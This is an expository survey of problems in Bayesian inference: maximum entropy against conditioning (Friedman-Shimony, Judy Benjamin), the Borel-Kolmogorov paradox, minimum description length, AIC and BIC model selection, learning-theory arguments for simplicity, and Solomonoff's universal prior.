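To condition on the average, the person needs a larger space of possibilities, each of which specifies both the result of a roll and something that determines the average. In 1971, Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony proved that conditioning in such a space can always agree with maximum entropy only if the person is already certain what the average will be.

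### The Friedman-Shimony theorem

Suppose a person knows nothing about a die and gives each face a probability of 1/6. They will learn only the expected value of a roll. Suppose also that, whatever value they learn, conditioning on it gives the same probabilities as maximum entropy.

Under maximum entropy, each face is more probable than the one before it by the same factor, r. This factor is 1 if the average is 3.5, about 1.88 if it is 5, and about 0.53 if it is 2. The probability of rolling a 3 or a 4 is therefore

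(r³ + r⁴) / (r + r² + r³ + r⁴ + r⁵ + r⁶) = 1 / (r² + 1 + 1/r²)

The sum of r² and 1/r² is 2 when r is 1 and greater than 2 for every other positive r. The probability of a 3 or a 4 is therefore 1/3 if the average is 3.5 and less than 1/3 if it is anything else. The probability is about 0.21 if the average is 2 or 5.

By the law of total probability, a person's present credence must equal the average of their possible credences after learning the evidence, weighted by the probability of each piece of evidence. The present credence in a 3 or a 4 is 1/3, and no later credence can be higher. If any lower credence had positive probability, the weighted average would be less than 1/3. The person must therefore assign probability 1 to the average roll being 3.5, the only value that keeps the credence at 1/3.

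Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, explains the difficulty in similar terms, arguing that if evidence might lower a probability but could never raise it, the probability was already too high. Holding such a probability also exposes the person to a sure loss over time. If they know that the average is either 2 or 5, they will pay $33.33 today for a bet that returns $100 on a 3 or a 4, then sell it back for about $20.81 once they learn the average, whichever it is.

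The 1971 proof assumed that one outcome equals the expected value, which fails for a die with an expected value of 3.5. Shimony (1973) removed this assumption in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*. If we plot the maximum entropy probabilities against the numbers on the faces, the curve bends upwards unless r is 1. A uniform prior requires the average of these curves to have the same height at every face, but an average of curves that bend upwards also bends upwards, so it cannot have the same height at three or more faces.

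Tribus and Motroni replied in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"* that the result shows consistency rather than conflict. In their view, "the expected roll is 3.5" and "I have no reason to prefer any face" lead to the same distribution because they mean the same thing. Friedman answered that this assumes the principle in dispute. Learning that the expected roll is 3.5 rules out a die loaded only towards 6, but someone with no reason to prefer any face may know nothing about the loading.

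The same problem arises if the person learns only that the average lies between two limits. If the limits include 3.5, maximum entropy gives the uniform distribution. Otherwise it gives the same answer as if the average were exactly at the limit nearer to 3.5. The probability of a 3 or a 4 still cannot rise, so the person has to be certain that the limits will include 3.5.

### Conditioning on long sequences

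Skyrms nevertheless proposed a larger space in which the two methods agree, in *Maximum entropy inference as a special case of conditionalization* (1985). Yu describes this space in *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space* (2025). Each possibility is a sequence of N rolls, and all 6^N sequences are equally probable. The information that the average is 5 becomes the event that the sequence has an average of 5, or very close to it. The person discards all sequences without such an average, then uses the remaining ones to calculate the probability that a roll shows each face.

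Ten sequences of three rolls have an average of 5, compared with 85,228 sequences of ten rolls. The table shows the resulting probabilities for the first roll.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rolls | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| Ten rolls | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.075 | 0.146 | 0.268 | 0.461 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.072 | 0.136 | 0.255 | 0.478 |

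As N increases, the probabilities converge on the maximum entropy distribution. This result, called the conditional limit theorem, holds because high-entropy frequencies can occur in more ways. For large N, the number of sequences with given frequencies is roughly 2^(N × H), where H is the entropy of the frequencies in bits. Only one sequence consists entirely of 5s, while about 2^(0.72N) sequences have a 6 four times out of five and a 1 otherwise, and about 2^(1.97N) have the maximum entropy frequencies. So when N is large, nearly all sequences with an average of 5 have frequencies very close to those of maximum entropy.

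Teddy Seidenfeld objected in 1986 that the agreement holds only in a degenerate probability model. Giving every sequence the same probability amounts to being certain that the die is fair and the rolls are independent. Nearly all long sequences have an average close to 3.5. For a thousand rolls, the probability that the average is 5 or more is less than one in 10^180. Skyrms's space therefore has the near-certainty in advance about the average that Friedman and Shimony's theorem requires. Seidenfeld concluded that maximum entropy is not an extension of conditioning.

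The physicist Arthur Hobson had already argued in 1972 that this certainty is harmless. A prediction with probability 1 is only the best that the available data allow, and it may be wrong if the data leave out something important. Yu agrees and adds that in an infinite space an event can have probability zero without being impossible. A person who assigns probability 1 to an average of 3.5 can still learn that it is 5 and revise their beliefs.

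This reply shows that the person can respond to surprising evidence, but it doesn't make their initial certainty reasonable. Shimony considers the die's centre of mass. If it is closer to one face, the opposite face will tend to land upwards. Someone certain that the long-run average is 3.5 must therefore give probability zero to most places the centre of mass might be. If they know only that the die is a cube with numbered faces, they have no basis for excluding those places.

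Friedman also rejects the assumption that the rolls are independent. If certain faces come up very often in the early rolls, they will probably come up often in later rolls, because the die may be loaded. But if all sequences are equally probable, the early rolls provide no evidence about the later ones. Van Horn's theorem had the same consequence for the ravens.

### Other ways to enlarge the space

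Yu argues that if the theorem is a problem for maximum entropy, it is also a problem for any attempt to condition on an average. The person has a prior over the faces, a rule for responding to each average, and a prior over the averages they might learn. Any two of these restrict the third. Yu considers an arbitrary rule that splits all the probability between the whole numbers on either side of the average, so an average of 4.5 would give 4 and 5 a probability of 1/2 each. A person who used this rule could not consider all averages from 1 to 6 equally likely, because 1 and 6 would then have prior probabilities of only 0.1 each.

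Another larger space consists of all the probability distributions that a die might have, with equal weight on each. If a three-sided die with faces 1, 2 and 3 has an average of 2, faces 1 and 3 must have the same probability, and the probability of a 2 can be anything from 0 to 1. All these values are equally likely, so conditioning raises the person's credence in a 2 from 1/3 to 1/2, while maximum entropy leaves it at 1/3. If the average is 2.5, the credence falls to 0.25 under conditioning and to about 0.27 under maximum entropy.

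In this space the person can be uncertain about the average, because some evidence would raise their credence in a 2 and other evidence would lower it. Yu is right that every such space includes a prior over the evidence. Yu also doubts that there is a principled way to rank these priors, but Shimony's example gives a reason to prefer some over others. Unlike Skyrms's prior, one that gives loaded dice a non-negligible probability lets the person learn from early rolls.

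Caticha (2012), in *Entropic Inference*, defends maximum entropy by rejecting the uniform prior in the cases where the paradox arises. Suppose we know that the average is the relevant fact about a three-sided die, but do not know its value. We could find the maximum entropy distribution for each possible average, then take the mean of these distributions. If all averages from 1 to 3 are equally likely, the probability of a 2 is about 0.24. Caticha considers this correct for someone who knows that the average matters. But someone who knows nothing about the die has no reason to single out the average of these labels, since relabelling the faces and averaging the new numbers would produce a bias against a different face. They should ignore the unknown average and keep the uniform distribution.

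This restores consistency, but only by making the prior depend on knowing which quantity is relevant. In physics we sometimes know this. When a system is in thermal equilibrium, its average energy is the relevant quantity even if no one has measured it. Friedman and Shimony's theorem seemed to require anyone who knows only a system's possible energies to be certain that its temperature is infinite. Caticha replies that such a system might not be in equilibrium, and so might not have a temperature. It is less clear what comparable knowledge would single out the average roll of an ordinary die.

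### Turning data into constraints

People seldom learn an expected value directly, and setting it equal to an observed average is only one way to turn data into a constraint. Uffink points out in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* that other ways can lead to very different probabilities.

The choice of what to average matters too. *The Principle of Maximum Entropy*, an online discussion of Uffink's papers, gives the example of a hundred die rolls, of which forty are a 1 or a 2. If we use only this count as a constraint, 1 and 2 each get a probability of 0.20 and the other faces each get 0.15. If the same rolls have an average of 4 and we use only that average, the probability of a 1 is about 0.10 and the probability of a 6 is about 0.25. The principle doesn't determine which of these summaries to use.

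Caticha accepts much of this criticism. Data alone do not provide a constraint, because a list of rolls also determines the average of their squares, their cubes and every other function. Even when we know which function is relevant, its observed average is not its expected value. Caticha recommends using maximum entropy to find the form of the distribution, leaving λ unknown, and then using Bayes' rule to estimate λ from the data. The most probable value of λ gives

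expected value = observed average − (1/n) × (slope of the log prior for λ)

where n is the number of observations. The correction disappears as n grows but can be substantial in small samples. On this approach conditioning handles the data, and maximum entropy contributes to the model.

### The Judy Benjamin problem

In 1981, Bas van Fraassen described a case in which the new information is a conditional probability. A soldier, Judy Benjamin, is lost. Half the area on her map is Blue territory and half is Red. The Red half is divided equally between a headquarters company's area and a second company's area, so her credences are 1/2 for Blue and 1/4 for each Red area. Her commanders then tell her by radio that they don't know where she is, but that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the headquarters area.

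Most people think that her credence in Blue should stay at 1/2, since she has learned only how to divide her credence between the two Red areas. Minimizing relative entropy raises it. If b is her new credence in Blue, the Red areas get 3/4 and 1/4 of the remaining 1 − b, and the relative entropy from her old credences is

b log(2b) + (1 − b) log[2(1 − b)] + (1 − b)K

Here K is the relative entropy of a 3-to-1 split from an even one, about 0.131 with natural logarithms. The first two terms together measure the shift in credence between Blue and Red, and their sum is smallest when b is 1/2. The last term measures the change in the odds within Red, and it falls as b rises. Near 1/2, a small increase in b adds almost nothing to the sum of the first two terms and reduces the last. The minimum is where b/(1 − b) = e^K, or about 1.14, so b is about 0.533.

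K is positive for any odds other than even. Judy's credence in Blue would therefore rise if the odds were 3 to 1 in favour of the second company's area, or 2 to 1 in favour of either. Before she turns on the radio, she knows that hearing such odds can raise her credence in Blue but never lower it. This is the same difficulty as with the die. To agree with conditioning, she must be certain in advance that the odds will be even.

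Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern showed in 1997 that conditioning can give the intuitive answer. Yu explains that their approach uses a space of probability distributions. For example, suppose Judy is unsure of the odds within Red territory and thinks they have nothing to do with whether she is in Red or Blue. If she then learns that the odds are 3 to 1, her credence in Blue stays at 1/2 and her credences in the two Red areas become 3/8 and 1/8. Her credence in Blue will be 1/2 whatever odds she hears, so she does not have to be certain of them in advance.

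Anubav Vasudevan defended the maximum entropy answer in 2020, using a larger space much as Skyrms did. Long sequences favour Blue, as an example with many lost soldiers shows. Each soldier is equally likely to be in any quarter of the map, and we learn that those in Red territory are divided 3 to 1 between its two areas. If four soldiers are in Red, 4 of the 16 ways of placing them give this division. If eight are in Red, only 28 of 256 do. The uneven division is therefore more likely when fewer soldiers are in Red, so learning of it is evidence that more are in Blue. With enough soldiers, the proportion in Blue is almost certainly close to 0.533.

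The two calculations rest on different interpretations of the radio message. If the odds describe where a group of soldiers that includes Judy actually ended up, and their positions are independent, she should raise her credence in Blue. If the odds describe a tendency within Red territory that is unrelated to how likely she is to be there, she should not. The wording of the message fits the second interpretation better. However, intuitions differ, and *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* (2014) argues that an intuitive approach to the case supports maximum entropy.

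A limiting case makes some increase in Judy's credence in Blue look less strange. If the odds in favour of the headquarters area were infinite, the message would exclude the second company's area, and both ordinary conditioning and minimizing relative entropy would raise her credence in Blue to 2/3. But finite odds do not exclude any of the places where she might have been.

### Conditioning on events of probability zero

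Conditioning has its own problem in these larger spaces. If a quantity can take any value in a range, each exact value usually has probability zero, and the formula for conditional probability becomes zero divided by zero. We can condition on a small range of values and then shrink the range, but the result may depend on how we shrink it, which is known as the Borel-Kolmogorov paradox.

In the best-known example, an object is equally likely to be anywhere on the Earth's surface, and we learn that it lies on a particular meridian. If we treat the meridian as the limit of ever-narrower strips of constant width, equal lengths of it are equally likely to contain the object, so the probability that the object is within 30 degrees of the equator is 1/3. If we treat it as the limit of ever-narrower regions between two lines of longitude, which taper towards the poles, the probability is 1/2.

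Judy's problem can have the same ambiguity. Suppose her prior for b is proportional to b(1 − b), and every division of Red between its two areas is equally likely. These assumptions give the original credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If we condition on the headquarters area having very nearly 3/4 of Red's probability, her credence in Blue stays at 1/2. We can also write the odds of 3 to 1 as h − 3s = 0, where h and s are the probabilities of the headquarters area and the second company's area. If we condition on h − 3s being very nearly zero, her credence in Blue rises to 2/3. This happens because h and s are both small when b is high, so a wider range of odds puts h − 3s close enough to zero.

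In *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, Trésor and Lukashchuk (2025) add a metric, a rule for measuring distance between possibilities. They find the distribution closest to the prior in relative entropy that keeps the average squared distance from the event below a limit, then reduce that limit towards zero. They prove that the resulting distribution, if there is one, is unique for a given metric. It matches ordinary conditioning when the event has positive probability. On the globe, measuring distance along the Earth's surface gives 1/3, and measuring it on a flat map of latitude and longitude gives 1/2.

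The metric must still be chosen, but sometimes the measuring instrument determines it. In a simulation with 2,000 trials at each noise level, Trésor and Lukashchuk inferred an object's orientation when one of its angles was known almost exactly. Only the analysis whose metric matched the instrument gave 90 per cent intervals that contained the truth at about the stated rate, though the two analyses agreed when the noise was small. This is good evidence that the right answer depends on how the information was obtained, which no rule that uses only the prior and the event can account for.

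### What the test problems can settle

The Friedman-Shimony theorem shows, without relying on intuitions about dice, that someone who has a uniform prior and is uncertain about the average cannot treat maximum entropy as equivalent to conditioning. A Bayesian who wants a single rule for all learning must therefore give up the uniform prior, the uncertainty, or the maximum entropy response.

Judy Benjamin's case is less decisive, because each side can add details to the story that make its own answer correct. The intuitive answer of 1/2 depends on the assumption that the odds within Red are unrelated to whether she is there. Her commanders could settle the matter by telling her how they arrived at the odds. She could then condition on what they told her, provided she had a prior over what they might have said.

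## Simplicity measured by code length and by model selection criteria

Someone who fits a curve to data needs a prior over possible curves. A polynomial of degree nine can pass exactly through any ten points with different horizontal positions, but few people would trust it to predict the eleventh if a straight line fits the first ten almost as well. Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simpler hypothesis.

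In 1978 the information theorist Jorma Rissanen made this advice precise by proposing to choose the hypothesis that gives the shortest description of the data. His minimum description length (MDL) principle is partly Bayesian inference expressed in code lengths instead of probabilities, and partly a competing method.

### Codes and probabilities

Suppose a weather station reports each day's weather in binary digits, using 0 for sun, 10 for cloud, 110 for rain and 111 for snow. No code word is the beginning of another, so the receiver always knows where one report ends and the next begins. Now consider all endless strings of 0s and 1s. Half of them start with 0, a quarter with 10, and an eighth each with 110 and 111. In general, a fraction 2^(−L) of the strings start with a given code word of L digits, and no string starts with two different code words. The fractions therefore add up to at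 most 1:

Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1

This is the Kraft inequality. Its converse also holds, so any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality belongs to some code. Code lengths and probabilities are therefore interchangeable. Apart from rounding, an outcome with probability P(x) can have a code word of length

L(x) = −log₂ P(x)

If half of all days are sunny, a quarter cloudy, an eighth rainy and an eighth snowy, the station's code has exactly these lengths. It uses 1.75 bits a day on average, which is the entropy of the weather and the lowest average possible.

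The original form of MDL uses a message in two parts. One part states a hypothesis H, and the other states the data D with the help of H. We choose the hypothesis that minimizes L(H) + L(D | H). If the code lengths come from a prior and a likelihood, this sum is

−log₂ P(H) − log₂ P(D | H) = −log₂ [P(H) × P(D | H)]

By Bayes' rule, the product in brackets is the posterior of H multiplied by P(D), and P(D) is the same for every hypothesis. The hypothesis with the highest posterior therefore gives the shortest message. With priors of 1/2, each hypothesis about the urn takes 1 bit to state. Reporting a violet draw takes another 0.58 bits under the mostly-violet hypothesis and 1.58 under the mostly-green one. The totals differ by 1 bit, which corresponds to odds of 2 to 1 in favor of the mostly-violet hypothesis.

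A Bayesian can also encode the data without choosing a hypothesis, by averaging the probabilities that the hypotheses give the data, weighted by their priors. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof that on any data this takes at most −log₂ w bits more than the best hypothesis would, where w is that hypothesis's prior. For the urn, this is at most 1 extra bit, even if neither hypothesis is true.

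The weak point of the two-part message is L(H). Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explains that there is only one reasonable code for the data given a hypothesis, but the same hypothesis can have a short description in one code and a very long one in another. Choosing a code for hypotheses amounts to choosing a prior. One response is to write every hypothesis as a computer program, which leads to Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff's universal prior. Rissanen eventually chose instead to stop encoding individual hypotheses.

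### A fair coin and a coin of unknown bias

Probability theory can favour a simple model even when the prior does not. Suppose a coin is either fair or has an unknown probability θ of landing heads, and we give each model a prior of 1/2. Within the second model, every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. We toss the coin ten times.

The fair coin gives every sequence of ten results a probability of 1/1024. To find the probability under the other model, we average over θ. For a particular sequence with h heads in n tosses, the average is

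∫ θ^h (1 − θ)^(n−h) dθ = h! (n − h)! / (n + 1)!

For six heads in ten tosses this is 1/2310, so the sequence favours the fair coin by about 2.3 to 1. For nine heads it is 1/110, so the sequence favours a coin of unknown bias by about 9 to 1.

In the first result, the simple model is favored even though a coin with θ = 0.6 fits six heads better than a fair coin does, by a factor of 1.22. This is because the flexible model's probability for the sequence is an average over all values of θ, including values such as 0.1 and 0.95 that fit badly. The probabilities of all 1,024 sequences must add up to 1, so a model that gives high probability to ten heads has less left for mixed sequences. The flexible model is favored only when the data are of a kind that the simple model makes improbable.

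The size of this effect, and sometimes its direction, depends on the prior over θ. Suppose we know that any bias is towards heads and that θ is at most 0.7, and we treat all values from 0.5 to 0.7 as equally likely. Six heads then favour the biased coin by 1.14 to 1. Under Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice that gives more weight to values near 0 and 1, they favour the fair coin by 3.3 to 1. Nine heads favour the biased coin under all three priors, by factors between 5 and 9.5.

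More data do not remove this dependence. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) gives a large-sample formula for a model's probability in which one factor is the prior density at the best-fitting parameter value. Halving that density halves the model's probability, whether the sample has a hundred tosses or a million. The preference for simplicity therefore follows from the probability axioms and conditioning, but its strength depends on a prior that they do not supply.

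### Where minimum description length departs from Bayes

Rissanen's later version of MDL assigns a single code to a whole model, such as the set of all possible biases. The best-known code of this kind uses the normalized maximum likelihood (NML) distribution. For each possible sequence, we take its probability under the parameter value that fits it best. These numbers add up to more than 1, so we divide each by their sum.

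For ten tosses of a coin of unknown bias, the sum is 4.66. Its logarithm, 2.22 bits, measures the complexity of the model. The code for any sequence is exactly 2.22 bits longer than it would be if we had known the best-fitting bias in advance. The table compares the code lengths in bits.

| | Fair coin | Unknown bias, uniform prior | Unknown bias, NML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 heads in 10 | 10 | 11.17 | 11.93 |
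| 9 heads in 10 | 10 | 6.78 | 6.91 |
| 10 heads in 10 | 10 | 3.46 | 2.22 |

The uniform prior does better on the first two sequences but worse on the last, where it uses 3.46 bits more than the best-fitting bias, which would make ten heads certain. Grünwald and Roos show that NML minimizes the number of extra bits in the worst case. It does so without a prior over θ or the assumption that any bias is the true one.

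This measure of complexity can also differ between models with the same number of parameters. In psychology, Stevens's power law and Fechner's logarithmic formula both relate a light's intensity to how bright it looks, and each has two adjustable parameters. Grünwald describes an experiment in which Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt drew many samples of four points from Fechner's formula and fitted both formulas to each sample. Stevens's formula still fitted better in 67 per cent of them. It is more flexible than Fechner's, so NML gives it a larger complexity penalty.

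For any fixed number of tosses, NML is a probability distribution and obeys the axioms. It departs from Bayesian inference when the number changes. If we plan two tosses, NML gives two heads a probability of 0.4. If we plan three, it gives heads on the first two a probability of 31/78, or about 0.397. No single prior over θ produces both numbers, so a Bayesian who used them would have to treat the decision to toss the coin a third time as evidence about the first two tosses. For large samples the difference becomes negligible, because NML's code lengths approach those of a Bayesian with Jeffreys' prior.

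Grünwald and Roos treat Bayesian averaging as one of several acceptable ways to assign a distribution to a model. The usual explanation of why Bayesians avoid overfitting is that a model's probabilities must add up to 1. Grünwald and Roos point out that this applies to any distribution, whether or not it comes from a prior. This is a fair objection to citing the explanation as evidence for Bayes in particular.

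Rissanen's philosophy differs from Bayesianism more than his formulas do. If we are sure that every model is false, it is hard to interpret a prior over models as a credence that one of them is true. For Rissanen there are only data and models, and a model is a language for describing regularities. "Noise" is whatever the current model fails to compress, and another model might compress it. Grünwald still wants MDL to find the true distribution when it is among the models, but he treats this as a check on the method rather than its purpose. MDL does not need to assume that any model is true, but it can still perform badly when all of them are wrong, as can Bayesian methods.

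Chris Wallace and David Boulton had published a related principle, minimum message length (MML), in 1968. Grünwald says the two methods are very similar in practice but rest on different philosophies. MML is explicitly Bayesian. The sender and receiver share a prior, and the sender states a parameter value and then the data. The sender must also decide how precisely to state the parameter.

Suppose a coin lands heads 540 times in 1,000 tosses and the prior over θ, the probability of heads, is uniform. Stating θ to many decimal places lengthens the first part of the message, while rounding it too coarsely lengthens the second. The best compromise is to round θ to a grid with steps of about 0.055. Stating and rounding θ adds about 4.9 bits, and the better fit removes only 4.6, so the message that assumes a fair coin is slightly shorter.

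### AIC and BIC

Many statisticians use simpler formulas. Let k be the number of adjustable parameters in a model, n the number of observations, and L the probability that the best-fitting parameter values give the data. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which Hirotugu Akaike introduced in 1973, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) are

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

where ln is the natural logarithm. The model with the lowest score wins. BIC has the heavier penalty for parameters whenever there are eight or more observations.

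AIC estimates how well a fitted model will predict new data. Fitting a parameter raises ln L on the old data by about 1/2 on average, compared with using its true value, and lowers the expected ln L on new data by about the same amount. The old-data ln L is therefore too high, as an estimate of the new-data ln L, by about 1 per parameter, and AIC corrects for this. BIC approximates −2 times the logarithm of a model's Bayesian probability, leaving out the terms that do not grow with n, including the one that contains the prior over the parameters.

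The two criteria select different models for the coin with 540 heads in 1,000 tosses. The fair-coin model has no adjustable parameters, and the biased-coin model has one.

| | Fair coin | Biased coin |
|---|---|---|
| −2 ln L | 1386.3 | 1379.9 |
| AIC | 1386.3 | 1381.9 |
| BIC | 1386.3 | 1386.8 |

AIC selects the biased coin and BIC selects the fair one. A full Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior over θ also favours the fair coin, but only by 1.03 to 1, or by 1.6 to 1 with Jeffreys' prior. The data therefore hardly discriminate between the models, which BIC's choice alone does not show.

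*A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) describes BIC as a procedure for identifying the true model and AIC as one for efficient estimation. If the coin is fair, using AIC, we will wrongly conclude that it is biased about 16 per cent of the time, however many times we toss it. With BIC, the error rate is less than 1 per cent after 1,000 tosses and falls towards zero with more tosses.

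But if the true probability of heads is 0.53, then after 1,000 tosses BIC will choose the false fair-coin model about three times out of four. That model's forecast is wrong by 0.03, which is worse than the typical error of about 0.016 from using the observed proportion of heads.

AIC has another advantage when none of the models is true. According to *Model Selection Techniques* (2018), AIC is efficient in such "nonparametric" problems and BIC is not. For example, no polynomial is correct for data from an exponential curve, so a good method will keep choosing higher degrees as the data accumulate.

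In 2005 the statistician Yuhong Yang proved that no criterion can fully combine the strengths of the two. *Almost the Best of Three Worlds* (2014) explains that the theorem concerns linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of several quantities to the data. In that setting, no criterion can both eventually identify the true model, which statisticians call consistency, and make the worst-case prediction error shrink at the fastest possible rate.

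In the coin example, this is because a consistent criterion must wrongly reject a fair coin less and less often as the sample grows. It must therefore require a larger and larger departure from 50 per cent, measured in standard errors, before it rejects the fair coin. At every sample size, some real bias is just too small to meet this requirement, and the resulting error, relative to the error from using the observed proportion, grows without limit as the sample grows. *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) proves a similar result for models that mix several distributions.

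A Bayesian can average the predictions of both models instead of choosing one. After 540 heads, with equal priors on the models and a uniform prior over θ, the averaged probability of heads on the next toss is about 0.52. But *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008) notes that Yang's theorem covers rules for combining models as well as for selecting one.

The same paper proposes a partial solution, the switch distribution, which allows for a simple model predicting best at first and a more complex one later. It achieves both goals under a different standard, in which we sum the errors over all sample sizes and keep the true distribution fixed as the sample grows. *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction* (2009) shows that the conflict also disappears if we exclude a certain set of parameter values. Both results change the problem Yang posed. Under the original standard, we still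 have to decide whether identifying the model or limiting the worst error matters more, and consistency in Jaynes's sense does not settle that.

### Why simplicity should matter

The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in 1994 that AIC explains the value of simplicity in science. Simple models often predict better because they are less likely to fit the noise in the data, and they can predict better even when they are false.

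They also raised a difficulty for their own view, the subfamily problem. After seeing 540 heads, someone could propose the model "θ is exactly 0.54". It has no adjustable parameters, so its AIC is 1379.9, which is better than that of either original model. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, replies to the corresponding problem in learning theory that guarantees about a method hold only for models chosen before the data arrive. A Bayesian can reply instead that there was no special reason to give θ = 0.54 a high prior before the tosses, and that proposing it afterwards does not provide one.

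In an earlier paper with the same main title, Sterkenburg (2023) defends Occam's razor without using priors. The setting is classification. A learner receives labelled examples, such as pictures marked "cat" or "not cat", and picks the rule from a given class that makes the fewest errors on them. The examples and all future cases come independently from the same unknown distribution. The goal is a guarantee that, whatever this distribution is, the chosen rule will probably do almost as well on new cases as the best rule in the class.

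Whether such a guarantee exists depends on the class's VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the largest number of cases for which the class contains a rule for every possible labelling. Straight lines can divide three points in a plane in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. The guarantee exists if and only if the dimension V is finite, and with m examples its margin of error is proportional to

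√[(V − ln δ) / m]

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. A smaller V gives a narrower margin. Sterkenburg calls this a means-ends argument: people who want reliable learning should use as simple a class as their background knowledge allows.

Simplicity in this sense is a property of classes of rules, not of individual rules, and it need not match the number of parameters. Sine waves with frequency as their only parameter have an infinite VC dimension. Judea Pearl had observed in 1978 that the same reasoning would apply to any equally small set of hypotheses, even if each took pages to write down. The guarantee also does not establish whether the class contains a good rule. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos took this to mean that the theory cannot justify a preference for simplicity. Sterkenburg accepts the premise but answers that a method can still be justified relative to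 the assumptions a person brings to the problem.

The 2026 paper extends the argument to learners who consider many classes at once and trade fit against complexity. Each class gets a weight w, the weights add up to at most 1, and the penalty for a class is proportional to

√[(V − ln w − ln δ) / m]

The term −ln w is the length, in nats, of a code word for a class with weight w. The weights look like a prior, but they need not be anyone's credences, and the guarantee holds for any weights chosen in advance.

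The learner can gain a lot from the penalty while risking little. Suppose there are a hundred nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, equal weights, and a 5 per cent chance of failure. The margin is a little over half of what it would be without the penalty if the best rule is in the 25th class, and about 2 per cent wider if the best rule appears only in the last class.

Norton holds that appeals to simplicity merely stand in for facts about the subject being studied. On this view, putting straight lines before quadratic curves helps only if the processes under study make straight lines more likely. Sterkenburg's calculation partly answers this by giving a reason to use some ordering, even without confidence that it matches the world. But it gives no reason to choose one ordering over another, so Norton's objection still applies to any particular judgment of simplicity. Sterkenburg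 also acknowledges that very large neural networks can learn well without an explicit penalty for complexity, which the classical theory does not explain.

The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, argues that instead of selecting a single hypothesis, scientists could report what follows from each plausible hypothesis that fits the evidence. He knows of no work in the philosophy of science on whether choosing by simplicity leads to good decisions. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, discuss Sterkenburg's argument and grant that simplicity may matter when comparing algorithms, but see no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Sterkenburg's argument does not rely on that belief, but it does require the examples to come from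 the same distribution as the future cases. This assumption often fails in the problems that concern Dominitz and Manski.

Dominitz and Manski's main example is missing data. Suppose two-thirds of the people in a survey respond, roughly the rate for a major US government survey in July 2025, and 60 per cent of them support a policy. Support in the whole group could be anywhere from 40 to 73 per cent, depending on the nonrespondents' views. A larger survey with the same response rate would not narrow this range. The simplest assumption is that nonrespondents have the same views as respondents, which gives 60 per cent, but no one can test this from the responses. A Bayesian would put a prior on how the two groups differ and average over the possibilities. Dominitz and Manski reject this too, because there is often little credible basis for such a prior, and they prefer to make decisions using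 the whole range.

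## Solomonoff's universal prior and the limits of computation

A Bayesian who wants one prior for every problem needs a list of all the hypotheses worth considering and a weight for each. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed using computer programs as the hypotheses and giving a program of L bits a weight of 2^(−L). His proposal keeps Bayes' rule and supplies the prior, which the rule does not specify.

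### Weighting programs by length

Suppose the data are a string x of 0s and 1s. Solomonoff's prior gives x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−L(p))

where the sum runs over every program p that makes a chosen universal computer print x, with or without further digits after it. A universal computer is one that can imitate any other with the help of a translation program. No program in the sum is the beginning of another, so by the Kraft inequality the weights add up to at most 1. The probability that the next digit is 1 is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

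Infinitely many programs print any given string, but two are enough to illustrate the rule. Suppose the data are 010101. An 8-bit program prints 01 repeatedly, and a 12-bit program prints 010101 and then 1s forever. Their weights are 1/256 and 1/4096, so the probability that the next digit is 0 is 16/17, or about 0.94.

The weights come from treating all long inputs alike. As with the weather station's code words, a fraction 2^(−L) of them start with a given program of L bits. M(x) is therefore the probability that the computer prints x when coin tosses supply its input. Programs can also express hypotheses about chance, so these need no separate treatment. For example, a program that makes the computer copy the rest of its input acts as the hypothesis that the digits come from a fair coin.

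Solomonoff's method is Bayesian inference. Each program gives the data a likelihood of 1 or 0, and conditioning rules out the programs that printed a wrong digit. Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) presents the prior as completing the Bayesian framework. Sterkenburg quotes the computer scientists Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, who write that it "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction.

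The length of the shortest program that prints x is called the Kolmogorov complexity of x, or K(x), after the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. A string of a million 1s has a low complexity. A string of a million coin-toss results almost always has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the string can print it. Weighting each hypothesis μ by 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the complexity of μ, gives the same prior as M up to a constant factor.

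No program can compute K for every string. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, introduces the subject with Berry's paradox, which concerns the smallest number that nobody can describe in twenty syllables or less. That phrase describes the number in English in only nineteen syllables, which is a contradiction. Similarly, if a program could compute K, a short program could search for a string with a complexity above a million bits and print it. But the string's complexity would then be low, because a short program prints it.

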